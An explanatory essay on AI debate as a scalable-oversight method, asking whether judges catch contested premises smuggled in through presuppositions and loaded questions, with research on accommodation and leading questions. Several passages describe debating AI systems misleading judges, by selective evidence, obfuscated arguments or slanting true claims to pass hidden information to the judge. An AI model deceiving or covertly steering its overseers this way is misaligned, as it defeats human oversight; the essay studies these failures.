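# Can judges in AI debate detect framings that smuggle in contested premises?

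## How AI debate is supposed to expose a bad argument

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, so over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins.

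AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar way to train a chatbot, people compare or score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. When people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards answers that merely sound right. Debate adds a second system with an incentive to point out what is wrong with an answer.

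Supporters of debate expect the opponent to point out a bad argument and the judge to recognise the fault. This expectation is easier to justify when the fault is a false statement than when it is a disputed claim built into the wording, the question, the list of options or the overall approach, because nobody states such a built-in claim and so nobody has to defend it.

### The rules of the game

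Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the game in its simplest form:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements until they reach a set limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one agent gains the other loses, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

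The judge also needs a standard to apply. Irving and colleagues suggest that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters often remove this option by assigning one debater the wrong answer, because they want to know whether honesty wins.

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and looking for details the other has missed. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

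"AI safety via debate" tested the idea in a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest one did not have to name its false digit in advance.

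### From a large question to one small step

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the counting of prime numbers, and a small version fits on the page. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when in fact there are six. The rules oblige her to split her count into two halves. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that one, and so on:

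- 1 to 16: 7 primes
  - 1 to 8: 4 primes
  - 9 to 16: 3 primes (Bob disputes this)
    - 13 to 16: 1 prime
    - 9 to 12: 2 primes (Bob disputes this)
      - 11 to 12: 1 prime
      - 9 to 10: 1 prime (Bob disputes this)
        - 10 is not prime
        - 9 is prime (the judge checks this)

Nine is three times three, so Alice loses. The judge has added a few pairs of numbers and tested a single number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count up to a billion would take about thirty rounds.

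Debates in ordinary language have the same structure, but their steps are less strict. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no further reply that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater has mentioned Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, and one who abandons the thread to propose Hawaii loses. The full case for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is too large for anyone to read. A single path through the tree is evidence about the rest because a skilled debater who lost would have taken a better branch if one existed.

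If the debaters play optimally, a judge who can run only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no tight limit on time. The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Under similar assumptions, the judge can have very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge looks only there. They estimate that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to look up about twenty bits.

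Everyone in the prime-counting debate accepts that the two halves add up to the whole. Outside arithmetic, debaters often dispute the rule for combining the answers to small questions into the answer to a large one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social science. Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of 99 published papers soundly support it, and everyone has agreed that a majority decides. If most of the papers don't soundly support it, at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about one chance in four of catching her by checking one of those 66 papers at random. If she claims only 50 papers, one error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob may win by objecting that her case is too fragile.

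The protocol is clever because Bob does not have to know where the error is. But he can only call the breakdown fragile or pick a sub-claim, so he cannot argue that counting papers is a poor way to settle the matter. Li and colleagues require that all parties agree on the rule at the start and that people can easily verify it. That is reasonable in a theory of debate, but it leaves no way to dispute the overall approach within the debate.

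### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with a procedure that lacks one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. The experimenters assign that answer at random, so the expert defends the right one half of the time. They designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback, because the judge faces one well-informed source that may be trying to mislead. In their study, the experts had read a story that the judges could not see, and judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Later experiments have not always reproduced this gap.

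Comparing debate with consultancy probably overstates debate's advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes consultancy as a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a real model may be right far more often. Open consultancy is a fairer test because the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

Either form of consultancy is a useful baseline for testing whether debate exposes premises hidden in the wording. A consultant has no reason to question wording that helps its case, so any objection has to come from the judge. If judges miss hidden premises as often in debates as in consultancies, the opponent has not helped to expose them.

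### Premises that nobody states

A premise is a claim that an argument relies on to reach its conclusion. A premise is contested if the other side, or an informed third party, would dispute it. A contested premise may well be true, but the judge should hear the dispute before relying on it. A smuggled premise is a contested premise that an argument relies on without asserting it. Speakers can smuggle in premises in several ways, including through presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted.

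Consider an invented question: "Should the hospital replace its failing triage software now, or wait until it costs a life?" Triage software ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Anyone who answers "now" or "wait" has let three claims pass:

- **The software is failing.** Perhaps it is. Perhaps it had two bad weeks after an update and has worked well since.
- **There are only two options.** The hospital could also repair the software, have nurses check its rankings, or replace it one department at a time.
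- **Delay is the risk that matters.** A hurried replacement can harm patients too, for instance if staff misread an unfamiliar screen.

Suppose Alice argues for replacing the software and Bob argues for waiting. The wording already puts Bob at a disadvantage because it makes his answer imply that he is willing to let a patient die. He says that the supplier cannot deliver before March. Alice replies that the contract requires delivery in January. The judge reads the contract, finds that Alice is right, and awards her the debate. As in the prime-counting game, the dispute narrowed to one step that the judge could check, and the judge checked it correctly. But the debate took all three premises for granted, so nobody asked whether the software is failing.

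Irving and colleagues described a related problem in 2018. They noted that because a debate follows a single line of argument, a debater's reply to a false statement may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the human judge does not. They also asked whether an agent could make a faulty but logical-looking step that its opponent would miss, and left that question to experiment.

### Four conditions for catching the flaw

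Debate can deal with a smuggled premise only if four conditions hold. First, the opponent must notice the premise. Second, the opponent must gain by raising it and have room to do so. Third, the judge must accept the objection. Fourth, the premise must then not influence the verdict.

Debaters with unlimited computing power would notice every flaw in an argument, but real ones do not. Li and colleagues observe that finding out which of an opponent's sub-claims is false may take far more computing than producing them did. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe a severe form of this problem, the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. A nurse could list the hospital's missing options in a minute, so the more likely failure there is that both debaters overlook the same thing. Irving and colleagues suggest running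 both sides on the same network to keep them evenly matched, and two copies of one model may well share the same assumptions.

Sometimes the mistaken assumption is the judge's own. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up to the 2018 proposal, describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected an easy mistake. The organisers addressed this by letting a judge ask questions throughout.

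An opponent may see the flaw but not point it out, because doing so gains him little. Bob gains by denying that the software is failing, since a working system strengthens the case for waiting. He also gains by describing the dangers of a hurried replacement. He gains much less by mentioning repair, which is neither side's answer. To give debaters more reason to expose such flaws, Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

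Whether Bob can object depends on the rules. In the digit experiment, debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, and the successful lies tended to be claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. Restricting a debate to "now" and "wait" could similarly prevent Bob from correcting the framing.

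Debate also depends on the judge accepting a correct objection. The PSPACE proof assumes a judge who never errs, but people are prone to belief bias, which means they weigh an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. A judge who has read for months that the software is failing may dismiss Bob's denial. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier that would make strong judges better and weak ones worse, with a threshold somewhere between them. At the time, nobody had located that threshold, and it might differ between questions.

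Recent work with AI judges suggests that debate helps when the critic notices a flaw and the judge accepts the objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic dispute a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what it said. The study covers only five pairings, and an objection to code is easier to test than an objection to the word "failing".

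A judge may accept an objection to a question's wording and still lean the way the wording pushed. Debate is especially vulnerable to this because exposing one flaw is supposed to be enough to win. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who has seen a debater's weaker point exposed as misleading will still believe the same debater's more emotional one. In the hospital debate, the emotional point is the death mentioned in the question, which the judge still sees however well Bob argues about the software's record.

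Even a judge who reaches the correct verdict may be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater could slant its reports slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and so pass the judge information about a matter outside the debate, in an amount that could grow with every round. The model measures what the transcript conveys, not what a human judge would come to believe. But in the hospital example too, the judge might be right to choose replacement and still come away convinced, without evidence, that the old software was about to kill someone.

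## Presuppositions: claims a sentence takes for granted

The hospital question takes for granted that the triage software is failing, so that claim is a presupposition. Linguists can test for presuppositions fairly reliably and can explain well why an ordinary denial leaves them unchallenged. They agree less about whether listeners check presupposed claims as carefully as stated ones.

Macagno (2023), in *Presuppositional Fallacies*, starts from a textbook definition under which sentence A presupposes claim B if A implies B and also implies that B is "taken for granted, treated as uncontroversial". The second condition separates presupposition from ordinary implication. "The hospital bought new software in May" implies that the hospital bought something in May, but a speaker can use the sentence to tell people that. A speaker who says "The new software arrived in May" takes it for granted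 that there is new software.

### Triggers and how to test for them

Presuppositions usually come from particular words and constructions, which linguists call triggers. These are some of the commonest:

| Trigger | Example | What the speaker takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the", "its") | "The failures in March delayed treatment." | There were failures in March. |
| "Stop" | "The board should stop ignoring the nurses." | The board has been ignoring the nurses. |
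| "Again" | "The software ranked a patient wrongly again." | It has ranked a patient wrongly before. |
| "Realise" | "The board does not realise that the software is dangerous." | The software is dangerous. |
| "Too" | "The software failed at the children's clinic too." | It failed somewhere else. |
| A "when" clause | "When the software crashed, nobody had a backup." | The software crashed. |

Small changes of wording can remove the presupposition. A speaker who says the board "does not believe" that the software is dangerous leaves open whether it is.

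To find a presupposition, change the sentence around it and see what survives:

- **Statement:** "The hospital will replace its failing triage software."
- **Negation:** "The hospital will not replace its failing triage software."
- **Question:** "Will the hospital replace its failing triage software?"
- **Conditional:** "If the hospital replaces its failing triage software, the nurses will need training."

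Only the plain statement commits the speaker to a replacement. All four sentences leave the listener thinking the software is failing, so the failure is presupposed. If Alice had said "The triage software is failing", Bob could have removed the claim by adding "not" to her sentence.

The tests have exceptions, which is why the definition says that a presupposition "normally" survives. "If the software is failing, the hospital should replace its failing software" doesn't take for granted that the software is failing, because the first half only supposes it. Someone can also say "The hospital won't replace its failing software, because the software isn't failing", though this sounds like a correction of someone else's words.

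Emphasis also affects whether a sentence with a false presupposition sounds false. In *Presupposition*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) discuss a famous pair of examples about the king of France, who does not exist. "The king of France is bald" strikes people as more odd than false. But if someone names the king of France as the visitor to an exhibition, the claim sounds false. A common explanation is that the king is now part of the focus, the part of the sentence that gives new information, and listeners treat new information as something to assess.

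The tests easily pick out "failing" in the hospital question. The restriction to two options also behaves like a presupposition, since a "this or that?" question normally takes for granted that one of the alternatives is right. But the idea that delay is the risk that matters has no trigger. It comes from what the question mentions and leaves out, so a judge who searched the wording for triggers would miss it.

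### Assertions, presuppositions and implicatures

When Alice asserts a claim, she invites Bob to agree or disagree with it, but when she presupposes one, she treats it as settled. She can also convey a claim through an implicature, which listeners infer from her choice to say what she did. Suppose the judge asks whether the software is safe and Alice replies, "It hasn't killed anyone yet." Her reply suggests that it might kill someone. If Bob objects, she can say she meant only that its record is clean so far. She can't back away from "its failing software" in the same way, because she can't sincerely use the phrase and deny that the software is failing.

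It is therefore reasonable to hold a debater responsible for a false presupposition. Viebahn's *Lying with Presuppositions* argues that speakers can lie with a presupposition, although many philosophers think that a lie has to be an assertion and that presupposing a claim does not assert it. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) studied how far each of these three ways of conveying a claim commits the speaker to it. *The weight of words* (Peters, Çapar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as showing that presupposition and assertion both require commitment. A judge told to reward the most useful true statement could penalise Alice for what "failing" presupposes just as if she had asserted it, if the judge notices the word.

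### How the claim gets in

The standard account comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. According to Stalnaker, people talking to each other share a common ground, the claims they all accept for the purpose of their conversation. Each accepted claim rules out some ways the world might be, and an assertion is a proposal to rule out more. A presupposition is a claim the speaker treats as already in the common ground.

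Speakers sometimes presuppose something that their listeners don't yet take for granted. Lewis observed in 1979 that listeners then tend to start taking it for granted at that moment, within limits and unless someone objects. He called this accommodation. It is usually harmless and saves time. Giunta and colleagues use the example of someone who apologises for being late because she had to take her cat to the vet. People who did not know that she had a cat simply add that fact to what they know.

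Suppose Alice now says, "The hospital can replace its failing software by January." The software may or may not be failing, and the hospital may or may not be able to replace it by January, so there are four possibilities.

1. Before Alice speaks, all four possibilities are open.
2. Her phrase "its failing software" fits the conversation only if everyone already accepts that the software is failing, which they do not.
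3. If nobody objects, the listeners drop the two possibilities in which the software works. This is the accommodation.
4. Alice's assertion now divides what remains. Either the hospital can replace its failing software by January, or it can't.
5. If Bob says "Yes", the software is failing and January is possible. If he says "No", the software is failing and January is impossible.

Let C be the set of open possibilities, p the presupposition and q the assertion. If Bob agrees with the assertion, the remaining possibilities are C ∩ p ∩ q, where both claims hold. If he denies it, they are C ∩ p ∩ not-q. The presupposition p holds in both cases because the listeners discarded the possibilities in which it is false before Bob answered. This order is logical, and the theory doesn't require anyone to go through the steps one at a time in their head.

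In the debate described earlier, Bob says that the supplier can't deliver before March. He rejects the January date but doesn't challenge the claim that the software is failing, which he may never have believed. For Stalnaker, accommodation requires only that people accept a claim for the sake of the conversation. It's fine for a debater to do that, but a judge who does it may base a verdict on the claim.

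### Blocking a presupposition, and what it costs

To reject the claim Alice took for granted, Bob has to stop discussing January and talk about her wording. Linguists use a stock phrase for this move: "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that the software was failing." The phrase also works as a test for presuppositions, because it is a natural reply to something the speaker took for granted but an odd reply to the speaker's main point. For example, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that January was possible" would be a strange reply to someone whose main point was that January was possible.

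The philosopher Rae Langton calls such a challenge blocking. On her account, a speaker who slips in a claim through a presupposition depends on listeners to let it pass, so a listener can make the attempt fail by refusing. Bob would need evidence that the software works to refute Alice's claim that it is failing, but he can block the claim just by asking who established it. Alice then has to defend it openly. A lawyer does much the same when objecting to a question that takes for granted something damaging to the witness.

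People seldom challenge presuppositions in ordinary conversation, and Giunta and colleagues collect several explanations. The linguist Oswald Ducrot wrote that listeners must accept presuppositions for the conversation to continue. Marina Sbisà, a philosopher of language, points out that refusing a presupposition means treating the person who relied on it as an illegitimate participant. Macagno adds that the challenger may look naive or unprepared for not knowing what everyone else seems to know. Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri, a linguist and one of Giunta's co-authors, thinks that because people so rarely challenge presuppositions aloud, they find little point in questioning them silently either.

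Some of these drawbacks to objecting are smaller in an AI debate, since Bob is supposed to oppose Alice and has no friendship to protect. But he can still look evasive if he responds to a point about January by questioning an adjective, and the objection uses up one of his turns. Waiting makes objecting harder, because once he has discussed delivery dates for the replacement for three turns, a judge could fairly ask why he didn't say earlier that nothing needed replacing.

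A judge who reads silently can't say "wait a minute" to the debater. The judge can only reject the presupposed claim privately, and Lombardi Vallauri thinks people skip that step.

### Do listeners check presupposed claims less carefully?

Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, makes the fullest case that listeners scrutinise presuppositions less than assertions. He argues that people become critical when they notice someone trying to change their beliefs, and an assertion makes the attempt obvious. A presupposition presents the claim as something the listener already believes, so the listener processes it shallowly, taking in enough to follow the sentence without evaluating the details. He and a colleague measured how much of various kinds of text consisted of presuppositions and other implicit devices carrying doubtful claims,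 and found 21% in political speeches and 0.08% in university lectures. So persuaders favour these devices, though that alone doesn't prove the devices work.

The best-known evidence is the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each type Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer "two", even when they know the Ark was Noah's. Giunta and colleagues note that the original 1981 experiment did not include a version that asserted the error. Follow-up work varied whether the error was the main point of the sentence, and people noticed it more often when it was. Emphasis may explain this as much as presupposition does.

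Psychologists found a more lasting effect in eyewitnesses. In one of four experiments in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), students watched a short film of a car failing to stop at a stop sign. Loftus then asked some of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and others how fast it was going "when it turned right". Minutes later, 53% of the students whose question mentioned the stop sign said they had seen one, against 35% of the rest.

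That presupposition was true, so the question may only have refreshed a real memory. In the other three experiments the presuppositions were false, and the students came back after a week:

- **Demonstrators.** Eight people had disrupted a class. Students who had answered a question about "the twelve demonstrators" later recalled 8.85 people on average, and those who had read "the four demonstrators" recalled 6.40.
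- **The barn.** After a question about a car's speed "when it passed the barn", 17.3% later said they had seen a barn. Without the barn in the question, 2.7% did. There was no barn.
- **Five missing objects.** One group answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus. Another answered questions that presupposed the object, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. A control group read about none of the objects. A week later, students wrongly reported the objects 15.6% of the time after direct questions, 29.2% after presuppositions and 8.4% in the control group.

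The experiment with five objects is the most informative because it shows that merely mentioning a bus accounts for only part of the effect. But Giunta and colleagues find two faults in it. First, the two questions differ in more than presupposition, because one makes people think about the bus and the other about the children. Second, the students who began with direct questions answered those same questions again a week later, while the other students were seeing them for the first time.

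### Accepting a claim and coming to believe it

Giunta and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these faults. They showed 86 Italian speakers a cartoon about a cat causing trouble in a bathroom, then had them listen to 20 sentences and mark each as true, false or "I don't know". Six were test sentences, each containing an error about the cartoon. For example, the cat eats some toothbrushes and dislikes them, but there are no combs. Some participants heard "The cat did not like the combs", which presupposes that there were combs. Others heard "There were combs, and the cat didn't like them", which asserts it. In a third version, the speaker presupposed the combs but stressed the word "combs".

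The researchers scored a correct answer as 1, "I don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. When the error was in a definite description, such as "the combs", presupposing it rather than asserting it lowered the average score by about 0.3. Stressing the phrase made almost no difference. The researchers found no reliable difference in this effect between definite descriptions and "when" clauses, such as "when the cat scratches its nose". Participants could always choose "I don't know", so they never had to give a wrong answer.

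A week later the same people judged the errors again, this time all in plain assertions. This tested belief, in Stalnaker's sense, because the original conversation was over. People who had first met an error in a "when" clause still did worse than those who had heard it asserted, by 0.24 points, or 0.22 if the speaker had stressed it. The gap was smaller for definite descriptions, at 0.18 points for unstressed phrases, which could be chance, and 0.02 for stressed ones.

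Giunta and colleagues suggest that accommodation involves two processes, a provisional acceptance that keeps the conversation going and a separate change in what the person believes. Stress might prevent the change in belief when the claim is simple, such as that some combs exist, but not when it describes a whole event. They call this interpretation speculative, and it rests on six test sentences per person. The immediate effect is better supported. In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, Giunta, Roccaforte and Pouscoulous compared children with adults and found that presupposition made people of every age more likely to accept false statements as true.

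A debate judge usually decides straight away, so the immediate effect can threaten the verdict, while the delayed effect matters only for what the judge believes afterwards.

### Persuasion and recall

Three experiments in German tested whether presuppositions make a message more persuasive than an equivalent assertion, whereas the cartoon experiment measured whether people caught mistakes. Readers saw a sentence of context, which either supported the presupposition or did not, followed by an advertisement or a political statement. They then rated the message on seven-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and relevance.

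In the first experiment, 124 people read advertisements for green products, with or without the word "too". Telling readers that they "too" can give up plastic bottles presupposes that other people can. In the second, 83 people read advertisements for health products, with or without "again". In the third, 76 people read political statements about equal opportunities, with verbs that work like "realise" or like "believe".

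When the context gave no support, the versions with a presupposition scored higher, by 0.23 points for "too", 0.33 for "again" and 0.59 for the verbs. When the context had already supplied the claim, this advantage disappeared, and for "again" the assertions scored 0.26 points higher. So the trigger words made a message more persuasive only when readers had to take a new claim for granted, as they would if a debater smuggled in a premise.

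These effects are modest, and the researchers asked readers to rate the message as a whole, not to say whether they believed the presupposed claim. People who cared more about the topic did not consistently respond more strongly to the unsupported presuppositions, although the researchers had expected them to.

A judge also has to remember that a debater relied on a claim. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues tested this with 117 Italian speakers and lightly edited tweets by politicians. One tweet used the definite description "the approval of the superbonus by the government", while another version stated that the government had approved the superbonus. After each tweet, participants said how sure they were that it contained the information. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that participants had an 86% chance of giving the most confident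 correct answer when the tweet stated the information, and a 54% chance when a definite description presupposed it.

The verb "continue" produced the opposite result. People had a 61% chance of being fully confident that a tweet contained the information when "continue" presupposed it, and 53% when the tweet stated it directly. Masia and colleagues suggest that readers may pay more attention to verbs because they tend to sit in the more prominent part of a sentence. They also suggest that the phrase "in the past" in their test questions may have confused people who were looking for matching words, since it appeared in neither version of the tweet.

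If the premises people miss are those in definite descriptions, a phrase like "its failing software" is a good way to hide one. A judge with a transcript can reread it and find the premise, but only after suspecting that one is there.

### Evidence against shallow processing

Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people read short texts, and found that readers worked harder on information when it was presupposed than when it was asserted. They had expected the opposite, on the theory that people skim over presuppositions. One text described Neanderthals, "who soon peopled Europe", and continued either with "The migration was confirmed by a very recent article" or with "There was a migration, confirmed by a very recent article". The first version, which presupposes the migration, produced a larger N400, a brain response that appears roughly 400 milliseconds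 after a word and grows when the word is harder to fit into its context.

The German experiments suggest the same thing. In the third, which tracked readers' eyes, people spent 3.8 seconds on a sentence whose presupposition was new to them and 2.6 seconds on one whose presupposition the context had supplied. The sentences that took more effort were also more persuasive.

Lombardi Vallauri reconciles this with his theory by distinguishing the effort of adding information to memory from the effort of checking it. A reader who meets "the migration" looks in memory for a migration, fails to find one and has to add it, which may leave less attention for asking whether the claim is true. The proposal is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions. If less effort and more effort are both signs of poor checking, measurements of effort can't show how well readers check a claim, and researchers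 have to measure the checking itself.

Peters and colleagues came closer to doing so, and their results favour the sceptics. They gave 200 people short stories containing claims that were asserted in some readers' versions and presupposed in others'. For example, in a story about the Nazca lines, the giant drawings in the Peruvian desert, the claim might be that the lines served as a solar calendar. Readers then rated the claim from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

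Claims presupposed by verbs like "realise" were about as credible as asserted claims, and those presupposed by words like "continue" were perhaps slightly less credible. Claims presupposed by "again" and "anymore" were clearly less credible than asserted ones; the data were nearly 700 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. Readers who knew something about a topic were less likely to accept false information about it, whether the story asserted or presupposed that information.

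"Again" made German advertisements more persuasive but made claims about Nazca less credible, perhaps because the two groups of readers had different tasks. The Germans judged how good an advertisement was, while the readers of the Nazca story judged whether a particular claim was true. Asking directly about a claim makes it the topic, as blocking does. If that explains the difference, presuppositions are dangerous mainly when nobody asks about them. That would fit Peters's result but not Giunta's delayed result, where people judged plain assertions and some still got them wrong.

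Müller (2024), in *The epistemic pragmatics of presupposition effects*, argues that linguists have overstated the manipulative power of presuppositions. She distinguishes three kinds of accommodation: people may accommodate a claim knowingly, unknowingly with no effect on their beliefs (as when someone answers the Moses question but still believes that Noah built the Ark), or unknowingly in a way that gives them a new belief. Only the third kind defeats a listener's vigilance, and it is the kind that matters for a debate judge. The experiments suggest that it happens, but they don't show how often it would happen to someone whose job is to look for faults.

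### A listener who knows that the speaker is partisan

Loftus's students had no reason to distrust the questionnaire, whereas a debate judge knows that Alice wants to win. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, tested whether knowing about such a motive protects people. They complained that earlier experiments presented presuppositions "as though they come from heaven", with no particular speaker or apparent motive.

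In their first experiment, 106 university students watched slides of a car accident and then answered questions. For some students, four of the questions contained a false presupposition, such as that there were bushes on a corner that had none. Some of these students also read that the questions came from the lawyer for the driver who had caused the accident. Two days later, everyone answered direct questions about the four nonexistent objects.

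The second experiment used 111 high-school students and replaced the questions with a written account of the accident that contained three false presuppositions. Some students read that the account came from an innocent bystander, and others read that it came from the driver at fault. They answered the direct questions immediately afterwards.

| Average number of missing objects that students reported seeing | No false presupposition | Neutral or unnamed source | Partisan source |
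|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (out of 4) | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Second experiment (out of 3) | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

In both experiments, questions attributed to a partisan source misled people significantly less than those attributed to a neutral or unnamed source, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is good news for debate, because two sentences about who had written the questions removed most of the harm without anyone having to point out the false claims.

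The partisan sources may still have had some effect, however. In the first experiment, the partisan source produced about a fifth of the increase that the unnamed source did. In the second, it produced nearly two fifths of the neutral source's increase. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It may also matter which partisan was the source. The lawyer had not seen the accident, so students could doubt the lawyer's knowledge as well as motives, but the driver had been there. An AI debater is more like the driver, since it usually knows more than the judge. The students had also seen the accident themselves, whereas a judge may have no independent memory of the facts to compare with a debater's wording.

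Other work on suspicion is mixed. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) found that vigilance towards a source improved reasoning about scientific evidence, but only for some people. Pantazi and colleagues confirmed that people tend to believe what they hear even when it is labelled false, and found that high personal stakes may reduce the tendency. A paid judge with hundreds of debates to assess has little at stake in any one. Peters and colleagues cite a finding that the wording of a claim interacts with the reliability of its source, which seems to come from a 2025 study by Giunta, Diana Mazzarella and Filippo Domaneschi. The poster gives neither the direction nor the size of the interaction. Language-model judges may start out worse than human ones, since *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß,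 2025) reports that such models often fail to challenge false presuppositions.

Dodd and Bradshaw's partisan conditions resemble consultancy more than debate, because the students heard from one interested party and no opponent. If most of the protection comes from a warning about motives, a judge who distrusts a lone consultant should already be fairly safe from the consultant's presuppositions. Debate would then improve on consultancy only if Bob blocks them.

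If Bob doesn't challenge the phrase "its failing software", his presence could make the judge more likely to accept it. A judge who knows that Alice is partisan has a reason to doubt the phrase. Bob, however, is partisan in the other direction, and he has just argued about delivery dates without questioning it. The judge may sensibly conclude that even Bob accepts that the software is failing. The rules of debate encourage this inference by leading the judge to expect an opponent to attack whatever is weak. But Bob may only have accommodated the phrase to get to his own point.

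Knowing that debaters are partisan helps a judge least when the presupposition is in the question being debated, because distrusting both debaters gives the judge no particular reason to distrust the question. Neither Alice nor Bob wrote "its failing triage software". The phrase came from whoever set up the debate, just as Loftus's students got their questions from an experimenter with no apparent side.

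## Loaded questions and what an objection to them achieves

The hospital question is a loaded question, because anyone who answers "now" or "wait" concedes a contested premise. Logic textbooks call this the fallacy of many questions, or of the complex question, and their usual example is "Have you stopped beating your wife?" Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, retells a story about the ancient Greek philosopher Alexinus, who asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The other man replied that he had neither beaten him nor stopped, but Alexinus insisted on a plain yes or no.

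The man gave what philosophers call a corrective answer, which rejects the terms of the question rather than accepting them as a direct answer would. A loaded question is harmful when a corrective answer would put the person answering at a disadvantage, or when the rules forbid one.

### The trap and the premise

Walton calls a question loaded if it presupposes something the respondent is not committed to. He considers it a fallacy only if it also traps the respondent, leaving them only answers that damage their own side. For example, if someone asks when you stopped cheating on your taxes, giving any date admits that you cheated.

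Walton gives the example of a police interrogation in which an investigator asked a young man with an intellectual disability whether he had hidden a murder weapon in the field or in the chimney. The man said the chimney, and the police searched it and found nothing. He had never been near the scene, and he later explained that he had picked one of the answers he was offered to please the investigator.

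A rival account comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a joint effort to settle a disagreement on its merits. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed it, blame the questioner for presenting a disputed claim as an agreed starting point. They consider this a fault whether or not the answer hurts the person who gives it.

The two accounts seem to differ on questions that trap someone fairly. Roosmaryn Pilgram and Leah Polcar, of the University of Amsterdam, imagine a man who says he has always treated his wife well. If someone asks whether he has stopped beating her, he loses the argument whatever he answers. But if he did beat her and everyone knows it, the asker is merely pointing out that he has contradicted himself.

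Pilgram and Polcar also discuss a real case, a 2001 BBC interview in which Jeremy Paxman reminded Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, of a promise to rebuild the National Health Service over five years of Labour government. Paxman asked whether Blair had underestimated the task, and Blair said he didn't think so. When Paxman asked why he had said it would take five years, Blair replied, "We didn't." Later in the interview he acknowledged that the promise was in his party's manifesto. Pilgram and Polcar conclude that Paxman was entitled to his presupposition and that Blair was the one arguing unfairly.

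This case is less of a problem for Walton than it looks, because he says a lawyer may ask the tax question once the witness has admitted to cheating. On both accounts, then, a judge has to know what the debaters have already established, not just how a question is worded, before condemning it. Suppose Alice asks Bob, "How many more patients must the software rank wrongly before you would replace it?" The question is awkward for Bob but fair if he has accepted her evidence of earlier wrong rankings. Otherwise, she is using "how many more" to smuggle in a premise he hasn't accepted.

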